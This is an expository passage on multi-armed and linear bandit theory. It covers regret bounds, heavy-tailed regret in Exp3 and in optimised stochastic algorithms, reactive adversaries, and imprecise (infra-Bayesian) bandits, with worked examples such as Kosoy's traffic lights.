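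The algorithm first plays each basis vector n times and estimates θ from the average rewards. It then plays the vector of length 1 in the estimated direction for the rest of the game. Exploration costs about ‖θ‖ per round, or dn‖θ‖ in total. The squared error of the estimate is about tr(Σ)/n. Because the ball is curved, a small error in direction reduces the reward only in proportion to its square, so each later round loses about tr(Σ)/(n‖θ‖). The total,

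dn‖θ‖ + T·tr(Σ)/(n‖θ‖),

is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it is then 2√(dT·tr(Σ)). With additive noise of variance 1, the squared error would be d/n instead, and the same calculation would give 2d√T.

The best n depends on the length of θ, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm starts with a high guess and keeps halving it, exploring more each time, until the estimates support the guess. If the covariance matrix is unknown too, the learner has to estimate the variances first, which adds a term of order d·T^(1/3). This term is smaller than √(dT) only if T exceeds d³. In the example, T equals d³ and the extra term is 10,000, so a small variance would not improve the bound.

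Parameter noise doesn't make the problem easier for every set of actions. For the cube and rounded cubes, Ezer and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d√(T·σ²), where σ² is the largest variance of any action's reward. The table compares the best possible rates, without constants and logarithms, when that variance is of order 1 wherever the action set allows it.

| Set of actions | Additive noise | Random vector | Adversary |
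|---|---|---|---|
| d separate arms | √(dT) | √(dT) | √(dT) |
| Unit ball | d√T | √(dT) | √(dT) |
| Unit ball moved away from the origin | d√T | d√T | d√T |
| Cube | d√T | d√T | d√T |

Only the second row shows a reversal. For general action sets, according to the lecture notes *bandit theory part ii* (2016), assuming independent noise had not led to better guarantees than the adversarial model. Its main advantage was that it allowed a simpler algorithm, which makes it easier to use further assumptions, such as that most entries of θ are zero.

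Those rates are for the worst θ. For a fixed θ and finitely many actions, regret can again grow like log T, and best-of-both-worlds algorithms for this case have existed since 2021. The first used tests to decide when to switch methods. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm without such tests. With K actions, its regret is of order √(dT log K) against an adversary and c*·log K·log T for random rewards. Here c* measures the regret needed to gather enough information to rule out every inferior action. It can be far smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, because a poor action may reveal a lot about the others.

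Their logarithmic guarantee for infinite sets requires an action's gap to be at least proportional to its distance from the best action. On the ball, the gap shrinks with the square of the distance, so the guarantee does not apply. Zhao and Tan also define the adversarial model more broadly, requiring only the expected loss to be linear. This broader model again contains the stochastic one, so the stochastic lower bounds apply to it too.

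### Action sets that change every round

In many applications the available actions change. A news site, for example, has different articles to recommend each day. This causes little difficulty under additive noise, because LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear rewards, has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, against the best available action in each round, even if the action sets are arbitrary.

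The natural adversarial counterpart compares the learner with fixed rules. Each rule has a vector φ and always picks the available action a with the largest ⟨a, φ⟩. In their 2020 textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári guaranteed regret of order √(dT log N) against N such rules, but only with an algorithm impractical for large N. They called finding a meaningful bound for a continuous set of rules "a fascinating challenge".

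If both the action sets and the rewards are arbitrary, no learner can meet this challenge. *Bypassing the Simulator* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) credits Gergely Neu and Julia Olkhovskaya with the argument, which shows that the problem is at least as hard as guessing which side of an unknown threshold a number is on. Two dimensions are enough for an example. In each round, the learner chooses between (x, 1) and (−x, −1), and a coin toss sets θₜ to (0, 1) or (0, −1). One action earns 1 and the other −1, so every learner averages 0.

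The adversary starts with x = 1/2. If the coin favours the first action, the next x is the midpoint of the remaining interval below the current x. Otherwise, it is the midpoint of the remaining interval above. Each round halves the interval in this way. At the end, some threshold c lies below every x for which the first action was right and above all the others. The rule φ = (1, −c) therefore picks the right action in all 10,000 rounds and earns 10,000. A comparison limited to a grid of thresholds would miss this rule, because after ten rounds the remaining interval is already shorter than 1/1,000.

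Researchers have made progress by letting the adversary control only the rewards and drawing each action set independently from a fixed distribution. The literature calls this problem the adversarial linear contextual bandit, and the one that LinUCB solves the stochastic linear contextual bandit. Neither is a robust version of the other, and Liu and colleagues describe them as "incomparable". The stochastic model allows arbitrary action sets but fixes θ, while the adversarial one allows arbitrary θₜ but requires random action sets.

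Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020), in *Efficient and robust algorithms for adversarial linear contextual bandits*, gave the first efficient algorithm for a closely related version, in which the learner sees a random vector of d features and each of K arms has its own loss vector. Its regret is of order √(KdT), up to logarithms, but the learner must know the distribution of the features. Later algorithms instead used a simulator that can draw any number of random action sets. Without a simulator, the best efficient algorithms had regret of order T^(5/6) until Liu and colleagues reduced it to d²√T. The running time of their algorithm still grows with the number of actions.

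van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, removed that limitation by turning the problem back into one with a fixed action set. Suppose the available actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in half the rounds, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the other half. A policy that picks (0, 1) from the first set and (1, 0) from the second has a mean action of (1/2, 1/2). Since the adversary chooses θₜ without knowing which set will come up, the policy's expected loss is the inner product of θₜ with this mean action. Choosing a policy is then the same as choosing a point from the fixed set of all possible mean actions.

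The learner has to estimate that set from a sample of action sets, so the losses it observes do not quite match the points it chose. The algorithm therefore needs a linear bandit method that tolerates small errors. Its regret is of order d²√T or √(d³T log K), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm only needs a way to find the best action for a given vector, without listing them all. This makes it practical for problems such as choosing a route through a network, where the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of links.

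For d = 100, d²√T falls below T only after 100 million rounds. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm with regret of order d√T, but its running time grows like T^d. It is still open whether an efficient algorithm can match that regret without a simulator, except when the actions are ordinary arms that are sometimes unavailable.

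## How widely regret varies around its average

Exp3's √T bound limits regret averaged over the learner's random draws, and UCB's logarithmic bound limits regret averaged over the random rewards. The regret in a single clinical trial or advertising campaign may be far from that average. In both models, algorithms with very low average regret occasionally lose a large part of what the best arm would have earned.

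### Two arms on which Exp3 sometimes fails

Lattimore and Szepesvári construct a table of losses on which Exp3's regret varies greatly. Arm 1's loss per round is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Arm 2's is α, between 1/4 and 1/2, in the first half and 0 in the second. With α = 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, the total loss is 5,000 for arm 1 and 1,500 for arm 2, so arm 2 is the best single arm.

During the first half, Exp3 rightly comes to prefer arm 1. Arm 1's estimated loss stays at zero, while arm 2's grows only when Exp3 plays arm 2, by 0.3 divided by the current probability of playing it. That probability therefore depends only on how often Exp3 has already played arm 2. The first 280 plays of arm 2 take about 2,800 rounds on average and lower the probability to about 1/1,000. The next play adds about 300 to arm 2's estimated loss, which lowers the probability to about 1/13,000. If Exp3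 happens to play arm 2 once more, the estimated loss grows by almost 4,000.

In the second half, arm 1's estimated total loss rises by about 1 per round, and Exp3 switches to arm 2 when that total reaches arm 2's. After 282 plays of arm 2, the totals are about 5,100 apart and only 5,000 rounds remain, so Exp3 stays with the wrong arm almost to the end. The table gives approximate values for each case.

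| Plays of arm 2 in the first half | Difference in estimated loss at halfway | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 or fewer | 830 or less | −580 or lower | 13% |
| 281 | 1,140 | −280 | 77% |
| 282 | 5,100 | 3,500 | 10% |

Lattimore and Szepesvári show that in long games, for a wide range of learning rates, Exp3's regret is at least T/4 with probability above 1/131. They choose α so that arm 2's probability reaches exactly 1/(8T) after at most T/8 rounds on average. At least half the time, T/4 or more rounds of the first half then remain, and Exp3 has a chance of about 1/32 of playing arm 2 again during them. If it does, arm 2's estimated loss jumps by at least 2T, and arm 1's cannot catch up in the T/2 rounds of the second half. Exp3 then loses T/2 in those rounds, while arm 2's total loss over the whole game is at most T/4.

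This is consistent with the √T bound on average regret because negative regret in most runs offsets the large losses, as in Auer and Chiang's theorem. In about 90% of runs here, Exp3 changes arm soon enough to do better than either arm alone, and the average regret is about 60. If regret could never be negative, an average of at most 167 would limit the chance of a regret of 2,500 or more to 167/2,500, or about 7%, and this limit would shrink like 1/√T in longer games.

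Lattimore and Szepesvári also simulate this example, running Exp3 500 times over 10,000 rounds for several values of α between 0.28 and 0.30, and plot the regret on an axis from −1,000 to 4,000. The median coincides with the upper quartile, which would happen if many runs played arm 2 the same number of times and so had nearly the same regret.

### Exp3-IX: a small bias that prevents large jumps

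Regret can vary widely because importance weighting divides losses by very small probabilities. If an arm has loss y and is chosen with probability P, the variance of its loss estimate is y²(1 − P)/P, which is roughly y²/P when P is small. Each large estimate also lowers the arm's probability, so the next large estimate would be even larger.

Exp3-IX, which Tomáš Kocák and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes only the denominator of the loss estimate, from P to P + γ, where γ is a small constant. No estimate can then exceed 1/γ. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.005, so one play of arm 2 in the example can add at most about 57 to its estimated loss.

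The estimates are now too low on average, especially for arms that the learner rarely plays. For an arm played with probability 1/1,000, the average estimate is only 16% of the true loss. Such an arm looks better than it is, so the algorithm tries it more often than Exp3 would. IX stands for this "implicit exploration".

In return, the bound holds for individual runs. With η = √(2 ln(K + 1)/(TK)) and γ = η/2, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hindsight regret is below

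√(8TK ln(K + 1)) + √(TK/(2 ln(K + 1)))·ln(1/δ) + ln((K + 1)/δ).

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 864 for δ = 1% and 1,752 for δ = one in a million. The chance of regret reaching 2,500 is less than one in two billion on every table, compared with about 10% for Exp3 on the table above. In the textbook's simulation of Exp3-IX on the same losses, the regret axis runs only from −800 to −400.

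A learner who chooses δ in advance and tunes the algorithm for it gets a bound that grows with √ln(1/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). The two values fall to 743 and 1,147, but each requires its own tuning. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no algorithm can achieve √ln(1/δ) growth for every δ at once, even when rewards are random.

Like the bound on average regret, this guarantee carries over to stochastic bandits with rewards between 0 and 1.

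### Random rewards and an unlucky start

Stochastic algorithms can have bad runs too, and those with the lowest average regret are especially prone to them. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins limit, the smallest long-run average regret possible for a given family of reward distributions. These include Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose confidence bounds fit the shape of the reward distribution. Fan and Glynn measure the regret of each run by adding up the gaps of the arms pulled, which excludes the randomness of individual rewards.

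In most runs with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the regret is about 2 ln T/Δ, with a standard deviation of about √(8 ln T)/Δ. With a gap Δ of 0.5 and a million rounds, these are about 55 and 21. But Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to a constant fraction of T. The Cauchy distribution has a tail this heavy and therefore has no mean, but regret does have a mean because it cannot exceed ΔT.

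A short calculation shows where the 1/x comes from. Suppose the better arm's first n rewards average m below the other arm's mean. The algorithm then treats it as an inferior arm with a gap of m, and after about 2 ln T/m² pulls it has enough evidence to leave that arm alone for the rest of the game. For this to happen, the average of those pulls must lie m + Δ below the arm's true mean, which has probability of about exp(−n(m + Δ)²/2). Substituting n = 2 ln T/m² gives

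T^(−(1 + Δ/m)²).

This is 1/T⁴ for m = Δ and about 1/T^1.21 for m = 10Δ, and it approaches 1/T as m grows. A more extreme start is less likely for any given number of pulls, but it takes fewer pulls to mislead the algorithm.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the worse arm, is far less likely to cause large regret. The algorithm keeps playing an arm it overestimates, and the new rewards soon correct the estimate. For regret to be large, the worse arm's rewards would have to be unusually high over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that even in runs with very large regret, the inferior arms' averages are close to their true means. The error is in the estimate for the best arm, which the algorithm hardly plays any more.

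Runs with regret of order T occur with probability of order 1/T, so they add only a constant to the expected regret, which grows like log T. But they make the average squared regret grow roughly like T, so the standard deviation grows roughly like √T.

The tail is somewhat lighter if rewards are 0 or 1, because the worst possible start is a run of zeros. If the two means are μ₁ > μ₂, the probability that regret exceeds x falls like x to the power −ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). The exponent is −2.32 for means of 0.8 and 0.5, but −1.15 for means of 0.55 and 0.5, so the tail is again close to 1/x when the gap is small.

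Fan and Glynn's exact results are for single-parameter families of distributions. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives upper bounds on the tail of the regret for a generalised KL-UCB that requires only a known range for the rewards or a known limit on their moments. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, the upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

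### When the noise is not what the algorithm assumes

A tail of 1/x is the heaviest that a logarithmic average allows, so an optimised algorithm has no margin for error in its assumptions. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but their true variance is σ₀². An unlucky start is then more likely than the algorithm allows for, and the probability of a regret above x falls like x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is the larger, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as

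T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is √T. The rewards are still independent draws from fixed distributions, and no one has tampered with them.

Fan and Glynn emphasise that any underestimate of the variance, however small, makes regret grow faster than logarithmically. This result concerns very long games. If the variance is 10% higher than assumed, the power of T that replaces the logarithm is T^0.09, which is about 3.5 after a million rounds, while ln T is about 14. Ignoring constants, the power overtakes the logarithm only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

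KL-UCB designed for rewards of 0 and 1 keeps its logarithmic regret for all independent rewards between 0 and 1, because no distribution on that range produces misleading averages more easily than a biased coin with the same mean. This guarantee depends on successive rewards being independent. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm gives a reward of 1 in 80% of its plays and the gap is 0.1. With independent rewards, the tail exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead gives a 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, its mean is unchanged but 0s come in longer runs. The exponent becomes −0.58, so the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.42.

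In that example, an arm's sequence advances only when the learner plays that arm. If the sequences advanced every round, the rewards would form a random table, and Exp3's √T bound would hold however strongly successive rewards depended on each other.

### More exploration for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB by increasing its exploration by a factor of 1 + b. The probability of regret above x then falls at least about as fast as x^(−(1 + b)), while expected regret is 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins limit. Setting b = 1 lowers the probability of regret proportional to T from about 1/T to about 1/T². In the example with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, it raises typical regret from 55 to about 111. With normal rewards, the change also keeps regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed one.

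They also prove that any algorithm with a tail this light on every problem in the family must have an average regret of at least 1 + b times the limit. The UCB algorithm described earlier, with a bonus of √(ln T/N), already has this extra regret, because it explores about twice as much as is optimal for normal rewards with variance 1/4, the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1. The calculation for an unlucky start then gives a probability of at most about 1/T².

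The learner must give up logarithmic average regret to make the probability of large regret fall faster than any power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, determine the tradeoff. If a learner who knows T accepts an average regret of order T^β on each fixed problem, the lowest achievable probability of a much larger regret is exp(−T^β), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With β = 1/2, the probability of a regret proportional to T is about exp(−√T), and the worst-case average can still be of order √T. With β = 0, the exponent contains only logarithms of T, and the probability falls like a power of T.

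If the learner does not know T, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x on a fixed problem is about exp(−x^β) instead. The order of the exponent stays the same when x is proportional to T, but moderately large regrets become more likely. For β = 1/2 and x = T^0.6, the probability is about exp(−T^0.3) instead of exp(−T^0.5).

Exp3-IX has a high-probability bound under which the chance of regret proportional to T is at most about exp(−c√T) for some constant c, whether the rewards are random or come from a fixed table. An optimised stochastic algorithm has much lower average regret on easy problems, but its chance of regret this large falls only like a power of T. So even in a purely stochastic bandit, an algorithm designed for an adversary can be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid very large losses.

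### A reactive adversary adds a factor that depends on K

The minimax average regret is of order √(KT) for both random rewards and oblivious adversaries. The regret that a learner can guarantee with probability 1 − δ also has the same order in both models. Lattimore and Szepesvári present a lower bound that Sébastien Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved in 2016. For every learner and every long enough game, there is a fixed table of rewards on which the regret is at least of order √(KT·log(1/δ)) with probability at least δ. An algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck matches this rate. The proof of the lower bound draws the table at random, with independent rounds and one arm slightly better than the rest, so random rewards are again as hard as any fixed table.

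Against a reactive adversary, the best known upper bound on regret was of order √(KT·log(K/δ)), from a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. Whether the extra log K was necessary remained open until *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) proved that it is, for small enough δ and long enough games. The paper is mainly about choosing several items at a time, and ordinary bandits are the special case of choosing one.

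In the simplest version of the proof, the adversary secretly picks K/32 of the arms and slightly reduces their losses. The reduction averages 2ε/3 and never exceeds ε, and it is hard to detect because all arms share the same random baseline loss in each round. Once the learner has played one of these arms 4T/K times, that arm's reduction ends permanently.

With 320 arms and a million rounds, there are ten discounted arms, and each keeps its discount for 12,500 plays, so the learner can receive a discount in at most 125,000 rounds. If the learner plays any of the ten too few times to use up its discount, that arm is discounted in all million rounds, and hindsight regret compares the learner with it. The learner's regret is then at least about εT/2.

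To avoid this, the learner must find every discounted arm, whereas finding one good arm is enough against a fixed table. Checking a single arm for a discount of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² plays, but avoiding a mistake on all K/32 arms takes about log K times as many. The adversary sets ε near √(K·log K/T), so that 4T/K plays are not quite enough. With constant probability the learner then misses at least one arm, and its regret is of order √(KT·log K).

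Part of this regret comes from the benchmark. If the learner had played the missed arm throughout, the discount would have ended after 4T/K plays, so no learner could have achieved the total used for that arm in hindsight regret. Policy regret excludes this part because it accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the comparison arm.

The table compares the best possible rates for bounded rewards, up to constants, for small δ and long games.

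| Source of the rewards | Pseudo-regret | Hindsight regret, with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distributions | √(KT) | √(KT·log(1/δ)) |
| Oblivious adversary | √(KT) | √(KT·log(1/δ)) |
| Reactive adversary | √(KT) | √(KT·log(K/δ)) |

The stochastic and adversarial models therefore have the same rate up to constants for pseudo-regret, and for single runs if the adversary is oblivious. For single runs against a reactive adversary, the rates differ by more than a constant, because for any fixed δ the ratio between the last two rates grows without limit as K increases. The ratio grows slowly, though, and is only about 1.6 with 1,000 arms and δ = 1%.

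## Imprecise bandits: competing with a guaranteed reward

The adversarial model makes a stochastic bandit robust by dropping the reward distributions. But a learner who can't assume that an arm has one fixed distribution may still be able to assume something weaker, such as that the arm's mean reward never falls below 0.5. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives each arm a fixed set of distributions and lets nature draw each reward from any member of the set. The learner competes with the highest average reward that any arm guarantees, rather than with the arm that turned out best.

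### From one distribution to a set

The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of probability distributions a credal set. (Convex means that the set contains all mixtures of its members.) In an imprecise bandit, every arm has a credal set that stays the same for the whole game. The learner does not know these sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, and at least one of them is true. In each round, the learner picks an arm and nature picks any distribution from that arm's set. Nature's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The lower expectation of arm i is

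v(i) = the smallest mean reward of any distribution in arm i's credal set,

and v* is the largest of these values. A learner who knew the sets could play the arm with the largest lower expectation throughout and expect at least T·v*, whatever nature did. The regret against the guaranteed value is

T·v* − E[ Σₜ xₜ(Aₜ) ],

and a bound on it has to hold for every way in which nature can choose from the sets.

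Stochastic bandits are the special case in which each set contains a single distribution. The lower expectation is then the ordinary mean, v* is μ*, and the formula gives the stochastic pseudo-regret. Kosoy notes that little changes if each set instead contains all distributions with a given mean, because the usual argument that averages settle near the mean still works.

At the other extreme, each set contains every distribution on rewards between 0 and 1. All lower expectations are then zero, so no policy can have positive regret, as in the strict robust counterpart of a bandit. Adversarial bandits also allow any rewards in this range but use a different benchmark, so they are not a special case of the imprecise model.

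### Two regrets over 1,000 rounds

Suppose arm A's mean can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and arm B's anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. The lower expectations are 0.4 and 0.5, so B guarantees more, and the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 500. To remove randomness, let each reward equal its arm's mean. The table compares always playing A with always playing B for three ways nature might choose the means.

| Nature pays (A, B) | Hindsight regret of "always A" | Hindsight regret of "always B" | Guaranteed-value regret of "always A" | Guaranteed-value regret of "always B" |
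|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 400 | −400 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 200 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Worst case | 200 | 400 | 100 | 0 |

A has the lower worst-case hindsight regret, at most 0.2 per round, but B has the higher guaranteed value, because it never earns less than 500.

A learner can lower its hindsight regret by noticing that A is giving high rewards. Low regret against the guaranteed value ensures a minimum reward, which low hindsight regret does not, but anything earned above that minimum makes no difference. In the first row, a learner who earns 500 and one who earns 900 both meet the standard. Calculating hindsight regret also requires knowing what reward the other arm would have given. Kosoy points out that in an imprecise bandit this isn't even well defined, since nature chooses an outcome only for the arm the learner played.

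With two arms, a learner can do well by both measures. We can write nature's possible responses in each round as a row with one entry per arm, so Exp3's guarantee against a reactive adversary applies. On average, Exp3 earns at most 53 less than the sum of B's entries, which is at least 500. It therefore earns at least 447 on average whatever nature does, and at least 847 if nature gives A a reward of 0.9 in every round. The argument works for any finite number of arms, and Kosoy leaves such problems to adversarial bandits. Imprecise bandits are meant for problems with very many or infinitely many arms.

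### Kosoy's traffic lights

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day and then measures the traffic. A stochastic bandit doesn't fit, because traffic depends on events in the city and on habits that drivers formed under earlier settings. An adversarial bandit doesn't fit either, because with infinitely many arms it needs rewards that vary regularly with the arm, for instance linearly. Otherwise one exact setting could be far better than all others, and no learner could be sure of finding it. The city cannot assume this regularity, because drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

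In a simplified version, residents of one district drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the road to each crosses a third road at a traffic light. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can change every day for any reason, including the light settings. The city wants to minimise total waiting time.

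A driver's average wait is the fraction of time the light is red times half the length of the red phase. With a 60-second cycle, the average wait is 3.3 seconds if the red phase lasts 20 seconds and 13.3 seconds if it lasts 40. If the beach road has the short red phase and the cinema road the long one, then in the worst case all the leisure drivers go to the cinema and wait 13.3 seconds on average. With 30 seconds of red on both roads, they wait 7.5 seconds wherever they go. Drivers on the third road, who pass both lights, wait 15 seconds in total instead of 16.7.

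To find the best guaranteed setting, the city has to learn only the two averages, which it can estimate from each day's traffic counts. It never has to predict the split. If the city instead tried ten durations for each of the four light phases and ran Exp3 on the 10,000 combinations, it would have no useful guarantee for about 184,000 days, or 500 years, because Exp3's regret bound would not fall below T until then.

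### The regret bound and what it assumes

Kosoy's main theorem makes four assumptions.

1. A hypothesis restricts only the mean outcome of each arm, where an outcome can contain more than the reward, such as the traffic counts.
2. The restriction consists of linear equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate as the outcome changes.
4. Vectors in a Z-dimensional space describe the hypotheses, and the equations are linear in these vectors as well as in the outcome.

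If each hypothesis imposes W equations, the regret against the guaranteed value is at most of order

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T,

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. The number of arms does not appear, because only arms that are best under some hypothesis matter.

R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the hypothesis. S measures the angle at which the allowed outcomes meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and under each hypothesis the mean outcome lies on some horizontal line. On the line at height 0.99, the reward can be as low as −0.14. The line at height 1 touches the disc only at the top, where the reward is 0. A mistake of 0.01 in the height can thus change the guaranteed reward by 0.14. Near the centre of the disc, the same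 mistake changes it by about 0.00005. Kosoy's earlier thesis shows that the dependence on R and S is unavoidable.

The second assumption excludes the example with arms A and B, where the hypotheses are inequalities on the mean reward. Kosoy reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds. The traffic example satisfies the assumption because the city sees the counts and "beach trips plus cinema trips average θ" is an equation, even though it doesn't fix how the trips are split between the two destinations.

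The algorithm, called IUCB, optimistically selects the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward from those that still fit the data. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes nature will produce the worst outcomes the hypothesis allows. IUCB then plays that hypothesis's best arm until its observations can narrow the set of hypotheses substantially. If the average outcome agrees with the hypothesis, the learner is earning at least the guaranteed reward and has no regret. If not, the outcomes rule out part of the remaining set.

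For stochastic linear bandits with d features, the bound is of order d²√T, a factor of d worse than the best possible rate.

### Which problems can be learnt

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, removed this factor, so their bound for the linear problem has Z in place of Z². The bound comes from a general theory that extends work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how badly earning reward and learning can conflict.

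Suppose the learner has a prediction of the outcome of each action. A hypothesis worries it only if the hypothesis promises much more reward than the learner expects to earn and the learner's actions would not reveal whether it is true. In simplified form, the coefficient is

min over p of max over M of ( v*(M) − the predicted average reward under p ).

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, and M ranges over the hypotheses whose average squared distance from the prediction, under p, is at most ε². The distance is zero when the prediction lies inside the hypothesis's credal set, because nature could then produce exactly what the learner expects. Appel and Kosoy soften the cutoff, so a hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance still counts for half.

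The algorithm plays the distribution p that achieves the minimum, and its regret is about 2T times the coefficient plus the total amount by which it overestimates rewards. The second term is new, because accurate predictions in an ordinary stochastic problem cannot overestimate rewards by much. But if the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the reward is always 0.8, a learner can predict 0.9 every round without contradicting the hypothesis, and still be wrong by 0.1 each time.

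The algorithm makes its predictions by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error is at most about 12 with probability 99%, however long the game lasts.

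The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. The table shows how they grow, leaving out logarithmic factors and the difficulty of prediction.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For a million rounds, the two bounds in the middle row are about 32,000 and 1,000. They are still good enough to decide whether a problem is learnable, meaning that some algorithm has regret of order T^q with q below 1, provided that prediction errors also grow more slowly than T.

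The theory also covers decisions that last several rounds, because an action can be a policy for a whole episode. This matters when rewards depend on earlier choices. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting for one round guarantees a reward of 1 and cooperating guarantees 0, so a learner who always defects has no regret against the guaranteed value. If one action covers ten rounds, cooperating throughout guarantees 27, while defecting throughout guarantees only 10.

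Appel and Kosoy give another reason to prefer the guaranteed value in longer problems in which the learner moves between states. Earlier work found cases in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their algorithm has regret of order √T against the guaranteed value, improving on the previous best bound of order T^(2/3), but they do not show how to run it efficiently.

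### Efficient algorithms and hard cases

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a linear version of the problem with infinitely many arms. The paper uses "robust bandits" as the newer name for imprecise bandits. The algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time if both the arms and the possible outcomes form balls.

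An earlier version played each arm in blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found that ending a block as soon as the outcomes depart far enough from the current estimate reduces this to order √T. A bad choice then adds at most about √T to the regret, instead of a full block's worth.

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when a round has finitely many possible results and the mean outcome is a list of their probabilities. In that case even a learner who knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently compute the arm with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which this computation is easy but learning is still hard.

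### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

Imprecise bandits grew out of infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (the online names of Appel and Kosoy), presented this theory as an answer to a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner's guarantees usually require one of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly, which is unrealistic if the world is more complicated than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed, and the learner assumes the worst about those parts.

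Critics object that no sensible person plans for the worst case. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that is no basis for choosing what to do today. The developers reply that the learner assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It still weighs the hypotheses by their prior probabilities, and one of them may be that strokes are rare.

They add that a hypothesis under which no choice matters has no influence on the learner's choice. Suppose a learner gives 95% probability to an ordinary two-armed bandit and 5% to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike at any time and end the game with nothing. The table shows the guaranteed value of each arm and of a third option, phoning relatives, which is worth a little under either hypothesis.

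| Choice | Ordinary game | Meteor possible | Weighted average | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Worse arm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Phone call | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The meteor lowers the value of both arms equally, so the learner still prefers the better one. But this reply depends on the learner having a probability for the meteor, here 5%. A learner who cannot assign one compares the entries in the last column and makes the phone call.

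Such a hypothesis is also harmless in Kosoy's bandit theorem, which uses no prior, because it guarantees nothing and every policy therefore meets its benchmark. Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must earn about as much as the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. In the example with arms A and B, suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that A's mean is always at least 0.7. If A pays 0.9 in every round, both hypotheses are true, and a learner who always plays B falls 200 short of the new benchmark of 700. How cautious a learner may be therefore depends on how specific its hypotheses are, and low regret does not ensure that it benefits from regularities that none of them describes.

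*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", but finds it plausible that the theory brings the underlying problem closer to a solution.

### The first experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, nature chose new means for the two arms in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The learner knew these ranges and always played arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round.

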